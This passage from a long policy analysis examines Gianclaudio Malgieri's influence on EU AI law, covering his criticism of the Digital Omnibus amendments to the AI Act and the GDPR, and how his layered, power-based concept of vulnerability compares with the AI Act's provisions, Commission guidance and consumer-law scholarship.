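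Kaminski's separate essay, *Voices In, Voices Out*, reviewed several laws and other instruments on participation and concluded that none adequately provides the transparency designed for affected people, or the access to expertise, that they need to participate effectively. In the welfare example, a claimants' group would need to see how often the software is wrong and about whom, and would need someone independent to explain the figures. Otherwise the group could say only that it was worried, and the city would probably learn nothing new.

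Malgieri and Santos allow for consulting representatives and experts where it is difficult to consult people directly. They also cite the Danish Institute's guidance that perceptions should count without being decisive, because people may not know that a system has harmed them. For example, someone who trusts a platform's promise to anonymise data won't complain if the anonymisation is faulty. Malgieri and Santos concede, however, that calling in experts may only pass the hard question to someone else.

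### His objections to the Digital Omnibus

Malgieri criticised the Digital Omnibus in interviews with EUobserver and Al Jazeera English in November 2025. His general complaint was that the EU was giving up its rights-based model for a more permissive one that suited industry. Leiden University's *The Digital Omnibus is a risk for our digital rights* summarises both interviews.

He also criticized another proposal in the package, which would amend the GDPR. He objected to making the definition of personal data depend on what each company says it can identify, to wider use of fully automated decisions in contracts, and to presuming that AI development is a legitimate reason to process personal data. According to Leiden University's *Risks of radical changes to some of the GDPR pillars*, he had said of an earlier leaked draft that large companies might gain more than the small ones the reform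 was meant to help.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the AI amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The amendment took effect three days later. The table compares his points on the AI Act with the final text of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and with the reasons in its recitals.

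| Malgieri's point (November 2025) | What the amended Act provides | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delays protection from high-risk AI | Duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Standards, guidance and national authorities are late |
| Exempts existing systems for longer | Systems already on the market stay exempt until their design changes significantly; those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 | Providers need time and clarity |
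| Replaces the AI literacy duty with encouragement | Duty kept but weakened: organisations must support staff literacy without guaranteeing any level | A strict duty burdens smaller firms in particular |
| Allows wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Allowed for all AI systems and models where strictly necessary, with safeguards | Bias can arise in any system and from a deployer's actions |
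| Expands real-world testing | Extended to more regulated products; member states may also allow it for products such as vehicles and aircraft | Innovation |
| Ends registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | Registration kept, with two fewer entries | Lower costs and proportionality |
| Welcome: closer contact between rights bodies and market surveillance authorities | Both must cooperate; rights bodies request AI Act documents through the surveillance authority | Clearer and stronger cooperation |

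The official reason for the delay is reasonable for many of the technical requirements, because a provider can't easily show that its system is accurate enough when the standard for accuracy doesn't exist. The reason is weaker for the FRIA, which depends more on knowledge of local circumstances than on engineering standards. The main thing missing for the FRIA was the template, which the AI Office was responsible for producing.

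Malgieri's position on sensitive data was more conditional. He accepted that such data could help to fight discrimination but called the processing highly intrusive. He wanted necessity tests, technical and organisational safeguards, a ban on passing the data on, rapid deletion and documentation. The final text contains all of these, but they mostly repeat conditions that the 2024 Act already set for providers of high-risk systems, so their inclusion does not show that anyone took up his suggestions.

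In an open letter of 15 April 2026, published by EDRi, campaign groups complained that the change Malgieri had welcomed would restrict the power of equality and human rights bodies to demand documents directly from companies and public institutions. Malgieri did not sign the letter. According to the final recitals, these bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. How much this helps varies by country, because a body with few powers of its own will now have to wait for the surveillance authority.

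Although the amendment loosened some rules, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, in effect from December 2026.

### When Article 27 applies

Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027. Aona gives August 2028 as a second date for AI in regulated products, but that seems to be a mistake, because Article 27 covers only the Act's list of high-risk uses.

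For many systems, the FRIA requirement will take effect later than December 2027. The exemption for existing systems covers "operators", which includes both deployers and providers. A bank whose credit-scoring system was on the market before that date therefore seems not to need a FRIA until the system's design changes significantly. The recitals extend the exemption to further copies of the same model, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged system to new banks under the exemption after that date.

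The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the general start date, so more systems qualify for the 2030 deadline. The city in the illustration could buy its fraud software in late 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years without a FRIA.

### The letter on registration

Malgieri also signed Access Now's joint letter *A call to EU legislators*, about a registration requirement in the Act that the Commission proposed to drop. The Act lets a provider decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. The provider is then exempt from the high-risk obligations, but Article 49(2) requires it to register the system in a public EU database.

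Fifty-two organisations and eight individuals signed the letter. Malgieri signed as a member of eLaw at Leiden. The Hub did not sign, but its workshop partner, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, did.

The signatories argued that without registration, the authorities would not know how many providers had exempted themselves, or whether one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also argued that honest providers would lose business to those that dodged the rules, and that people affected by a system would lack the information to challenge its exemption.

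They contrasted these harms with the Commission's own estimate that registration takes at most two and a half working hours on average, so dropping it would save about 100 euros per company. That makes the Commission's case look very weak. The figure covers only the time spent filling in the form, and some companies may care more about the attention a public entry could bring. That is hardly a reason to abolish the register, though, since its purpose is to attract attention.

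The Parliament and the Council both restored the registration duty before the trilogue began, as EDRi noted in April. They left out two entries, which the final law also omits. Providers still have to state which exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why it applies or list the countries where they sell the system. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and the people affected cannot. Without the list of countries, the register also can't be used for the comparison between member states that the signatories had put first.

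## How far has his idea of vulnerability spread in European AI governance?

Malgieri argues that people are vulnerable to different degrees, depending on the situation and on who has power over them. Parts of the AI Act fit this account closely, but there is little sign that they came from him. The wording that fits best was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and several scholars who share his view drew on the same older theorists. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities still relies on a short list of categories.

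### Layers instead of labels

Lawyers and ethics committees have usually treated vulnerability as a feature of certain groups, such as children, asylum seekers or people with disabilities. In *Vulnerable data subjects* (2020), Malgieri and Jędrzej Niklas, then at Cardiff University, discuss the main objection, that such labels can stigmatise the people they are meant to protect.

The best-known alternative comes from Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist. She argues that vulnerability is part of being human, because everyone can be physically harmed and depends on others. She concludes that the state should build its institutions around vulnerable people instead of an imagined self-sufficient citizen. Her critics reply that this distracts from the injustice that particular groups suffer.

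Malgieri and Niklas try to keep both insights by borrowing from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as a set of layers. Everyone is vulnerable, but some people have more layers than others, and layers can come and go. Legal protection should increase with the number and seriousness of a person's layers. Some layers also trigger others, which Luna calls a cascade.

Suppose a woman claims benefits from the city with the fraud-detection software. She depends on the city for her income, which is one layer of vulnerability. If she reads the local language badly, she may not understand a letter asking for documents, which is another. If a stopped payment would make her lose her home, and that would interrupt her medical treatment, the first layer sets off a cascade, and the city should deal with that layer first. None of this makes her especially vulnerable in unrelated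 situations, such as buying shoes.

Malgieri and Niklas used the idea to interpret the GDPR, including its rules on consent and data protection impact assessments. In 2022 Malgieri and Gloria González Fuster called Luna's theory a possible "third way" between the universal and group-based views, with gender as their test case. Malgieri then developed it in a book, *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (2023). Winau (2024) describes the book's approach as a tool for making unequal power relationships fairer. According to the review site Jotwell, Malgieri accepts that the GDPR lacks explicit protections for people in precarious situations and that new laws are needed.

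Fineman and Luna therefore supplied most of the theory. Malgieri's own contribution was mainly to apply it to data protection and later to AI.

### Two kinds of vulnerability in the AI Act

The AI Act often mentions vulnerability but never defines it. In *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a May 2024 essay for Oxford University Press, Malgieri counted 16 references and found that their wording varied greatly.

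He thinks Article 7(2)(h) comes closest to a proper concept of vulnerability. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account any imbalance of power, and whether the people affected are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer". The article lists status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, and age as causes. Malgieri points out that a person can be in a vulnerable position without being a vulnerable person, and that the words "in particular" leave room for other causes. The Act's preamble also describes benefit claimants and migrants as dependent on the authorities, which he connects to Fineman.

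Article 5(1)(b) is much narrower. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Malgieri warns that this may leave out employees, patients without disabilities, gamblers, people addicted to social media and victims of gender-based violence. For example, the ban might not cover a betting company's system that learns when a gambler is most likely to relapse and sends an offer at that moment, if the gambler is not young, disabled or poor.

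Other rules cover part of this gap. The Act separately bans harmful manipulative techniques, whoever the target is. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. EU consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices, whether or not they involve AI. Employers generally may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, a ban that the preamble explains partly by the imbalance of power at work. The hardest cases are well-timed offers that a company makes openly and without deceiving anyone.

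Malgieri accepts that a ban must be clear enough for companies to know in advance what it forbids. Clarity matters all the more because a company that breaks the ban can be fined 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But he finds the phrase "social or economic situation" far from clear.

Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, doubts that Article 7's wording on power can help to interpret the ban. The ban requires a yes-or-no judgment about exploitation, while under Article 7 the Commission compares effects on groups at a general level. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, are more hopeful and think courts could use Article 7 to decide what counts as high-risk. But they concede that the article gives people in a weak position no protection they can invoke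 directly, because it only guides the Commission in revising the high-risk list.

### A single reading of the Act

Malgieri and Maria-Lucia Rebrean, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, tried to bring these scattered references together in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025). Rebrean presented the paper in Athens that June at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. According to Leiden University's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025), Malgieri and Rebrean propose a layered interpretation that could guide the Act's bans, its requirements for high-risk systems and its enforcement.

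They define vulnerability as a risk to a person's rights that arises when that person depends on someone more powerful, and the person's resilience affects how great the risk is. In the welfare example, the claimant depends on the city, but savings or help from a legal advice centre would make her more resilient. A provider could use this definition when it considers "other vulnerable groups" in its risk management, as Article 9 requires, and a market surveillance authority could use it to decide which systems to examine first.

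The definition would have less effect on the ban. An interpreter might read "social situation" broadly enough to include a victim of domestic violence. But dependence on a powerful company is not itself one of the three grounds, and adding a fourth would require a change in the law.

### What the Commission had already written

The 2020 article appeared nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it could in principle have influenced the proposal. The table compares the proposal with the final wording.

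| | Commission proposal (April 2021) | AI Act as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b) | Specific groups; age or physical or mental disability | Individuals or specific groups; age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Criterion for adding high-risk uses, Article 7(2) | Vulnerable position towards the user of the system, due in particular to an imbalance of power, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age | Imbalance of power, or a vulnerable position towards the deployer, due in particular to status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age |

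The Commission's proposal already described vulnerability as a position in relation to someone else and linked it to power. The legislators later added status and authority and made an imbalance of power sufficient on its own, but these changes only extended an idea that was in the proposal.

The Commission could also have taken that idea from sources other than Malgieri. In their 2017 guidelines on DPIAs, the EU's data protection authorities explained their concern for "vulnerable data subjects" by the imbalance of power between those people and the organisations using their data, and gave employees as one example. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI asked developers to pay attention both to vulnerable groups and to unequal power, such as that between employers and workers. Malgieri and Niklas cite the expert group's guidelines in their article. Galli and Novelli write that the criteria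 in Article 7(2) resemble those the Commission used to draw up the original high-risk list.

The ban became broader during the negotiations. By December 2022, the Council had added social and economic situations to its version. Leiden University lists a July 2022 blog post on the draft Act by Malgieri and Simone van der Hof, but it was about children, whom the ban already covered.

FRIAs were the part of the Act Malgieri had campaigned for most, but the legislators dropped the Parliament's reference to marginalised and vulnerable groups from the final Article 27, as Galli and Novelli note. Malgieri's 2024 essay includes Article 27 among the provisions that require an analysis of vulnerabilities, but the article refers only to the people and groups likely to be affected. A careful deployer would still look at who among them was most vulnerable, so the article leaves room for his idea without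 adopting his vocabulary.

### Citations and official guidance

According to Malgieri's Leiden profile, the European Commission, the Council of Europe and an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice have cited his work. An Advocate General gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules. The profile doesn't name the documents or their subjects, and no official document citing him on vulnerability has been found.

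The citations may well concern something other than vulnerability. Malgieri has written for years about the right to an explanation of automated decisions, partly with researchers from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. EU research money paid for open access to the 2020 article, but the EU funds much research whose conclusions it never adopts.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define "vulnerabilities" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional and physical weaknesses. But according to the law firm Holla's *The AI Act explained*, the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies only if the weakness results from one of three listed grounds. Holla's examples are a toy robot that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges and a system that misleads elderly people with dementia about their finances. According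 to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the system must also go beyond "lawful persuasion" to be banned.

The Commission is a little more flexible about social and economic situations. It mainly has lasting characteristics in mind, but accepts that temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count. It excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. A gambler deep in debt might therefore be protected while a wealthy gambler with the same addiction is not.

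The guidelines take a narrow view of vulnerability, with some room for context. They reflect Malgieri's point that circumstances change but not his point about power, since depending on the company behind the system is not enough to make a person vulnerable. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could still read the ban differently.

### Who else uses the idea

Scholars outside Malgieri's immediate circle read his work. Galli and Novelli, at the University of Bologna, cite his book as an example of how legal scholars have begun to treat vulnerability as a factor in assessing risk. But they cite Luna when discussing layers of vulnerability, and rely on Fineman and other philosophers for their discussion of power.

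Others also go back to the older sources. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, builds a theory of "algorithmic vulnerability" on Fineman's work. She argues that the law relies on identifying vulnerable people in advance, while AI can create vulnerabilities that nobody foresaw. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on chatbots and other humanlike AI, takes its layered view of vulnerability from Luna. Both arguments could be much the same without Malgieri's work on vulnerability.

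Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that his idea has spread. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines the FRIA through vulnerability and overlapping forms of disadvantage. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Helm and colleagues, 2026) shifts attention from vulnerable people to the practices that make them vulnerable, which is close to Malgieri's position. Its title contains "vulnerable data subjects", the phrase Malgieri and Niklas used as the title of their own paper, but the data protection authorities had used that phrase three years before they did.

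The most practical application so far comes from his own group. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision tree for checking how large online platforms affect fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act. Malgieri and Rebrean are among the seven co-authors, four of whom are at Leiden. The assessor takes one part of a platform at a time, such as its recommendations or its advertising, and asks whom it could put in a vulnerable position, rather than starting with a list of vulnerable groups. One example is LGBTQ+ politicians during an election campaign. The tool also draws on Malgieri and Santos's method for judging severity, and the team refined it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts. The paper shows that the idea can be turned into a procedure, but not yet that platforms or auditors want to use it.

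### The consumer lawyers' version

At about the same time, Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam and her colleagues developed a similar idea in consumer law, which they call "digital vulnerability". They argue that online shops and platforms can observe their customers, test what works on them and adjust the design accordingly, so even a well-informed consumer is at a disadvantage.

The two approaches overlap, but Helberger and her colleagues begin with the design of digital markets, which affects everyone who uses them. Malgieri begins with the relationship between a person and an organisation, which can also be an employer or a welfare office, and he puts more weight on differences between people.

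EU consumer policy has sources for this idea other than Malgieri's work, which matters for measuring his influence. The Commission described consumer vulnerability as dynamic and situational in its December 2021 guidance on unfair commercial practices. How to define vulnerability is now also being debated for the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission has been preparing. If that law adopts a relational view of vulnerability, Helberger's work with the European consumer organisation BEUC will be at least as likely a source as Malgieri's.

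Malgieri has also contributed to the consumer debate, for example with a 2024 book chapter on consumers in the metaverse, so the two lines of work are becoming harder to separate.

### VULNERA and RESOCIAL

Malgieri can spread the idea through VULNERA, an international observatory on vulnerability in data protection. He coordinates the observatory, which he launched around the 2022 Brussels Privacy Symposium. In 2023, VULNERA published a report on human vulnerability in the metaverse with the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights, a campaign group.

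RESOCIAL, the Dutch project he led at Leiden, studies vulnerability and resilience on social media, with funding from NWO and ZonMw. It brings in other disciplines, which could help with a weakness of the legal theory. Lawyers can argue that dependence on a platform makes people vulnerable, but finding out when it does takes empirical research. *Mapping Social Media Dependency*, a 2026 conference paper by Malgieri, Rebrean and others, examines practical and psychological reliance on platforms as causes of "digital vulnerability".

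These projects have given the idea an audience and younger researchers to work on it. Malgieri has written the entry on vulnerability for a Routledge encyclopaedia of privacy and data protection. This is a sign of recognition, though one of the encyclopaedia's editors is González Fuster, his co-author and fellow editor of the AI Act commentary.

### Vulnerability created by the machine

Galli and Novelli mainly criticise the AI Act for overlooking vulnerability that comes from interacting with AI itself. Article 7 is about the relationship between a person and a deployer, which may be just as unequal without any AI. An asylum seeker depends on the border authorities whether they use software or paper files. Galli and Novelli think the Act misses how the design of a system can make its users more or less vulnerable.

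For example, a user with no particular weakness may become attached to a companion chatbot over several months because it remembers everything, is always available and never loses patience. Malgieri's theory can describe this as a growing dependence on the company that runs the chatbot. But because the theory focuses on the company's power, an assessor using it could easily miss the design features that produced the attachment.

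Galli and Novelli suggest treating interaction with AI as a "specific social situation" under Article 5(1)(b). That reading seems too broad. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, and anyone can also talk to a chatbot, so the word "specific" would no longer limit the provision if it covered every user.

### Does a term that fits everyone guide anyone?

The same difficulty affects the concept as a whole. *Vulnerability*, a post on the blog Transformative Private Law, calls it a catch-all term that often alludes to harm without helping anyone apply the law, and uses the AI Act as an example. Catalina Goanta, a law scholar at Utrecht University, argues in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* that if anyone can be vulnerable online, nobody is. She is criticising proposals in consumer law, but most of her objections apply to Malgieri's account too. She fears that individual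 assessments will distract from children and others who always need protection, that companies won't know what the law requires, and that courts in different countries will reach different answers.

The layered account answers part of this. Everyone can be vulnerable without being equally vulnerable, and Luna's cascades also give an order of priority, as the welfare example shows. Transformative Private Law argues that the term usually comes without any way to distinguish degrees of vulnerability, and layers are at least an attempt to provide one.

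The problem of legal certainty remains unsolved, because nobody has established how many layers of vulnerability a person must have before a company has to act differently, or how to compare one serious layer with three minor ones. This uncertainty is tolerable in an impact assessment, where the city can choose stronger or weaker safeguards to suit its claimants' circumstances, but much less so in a ban, where a company is either breaking the law or not.

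Bello y Villarino proposes bringing context into the ban by letting courts decide individual claims first. His model is a Spanish law of 1908 under which a lender is fined after courts have annulled three of its contracts as usurious. Regulators could then act on a pattern of judgments about betting advertisements, for example. This would make the rules clearer over time, but the first gamblers would have to sue before anyone knew what the ban covered.

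Goanta also doubts that companies can measure vulnerability accurately. A betting company that had to count each customer's layers of vulnerability would need to know about debts, illnesses and family troubles, which it could then exploit. The decision tree by Sekwenz and colleagues reduces this risk because the assessor examines situations that a platform creates and doesn't have to profile every user.

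The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a think tank with corporate members, also objects to new consumer rules based on fixed categories such as age or health status, because the rules would overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. But with fixed categories, a company knows in advance whom it must not exploit. If the EU wants to protect gamblers under Article 5(1)(b), adding addiction to the list would probably help them more than replacing the list with layers.
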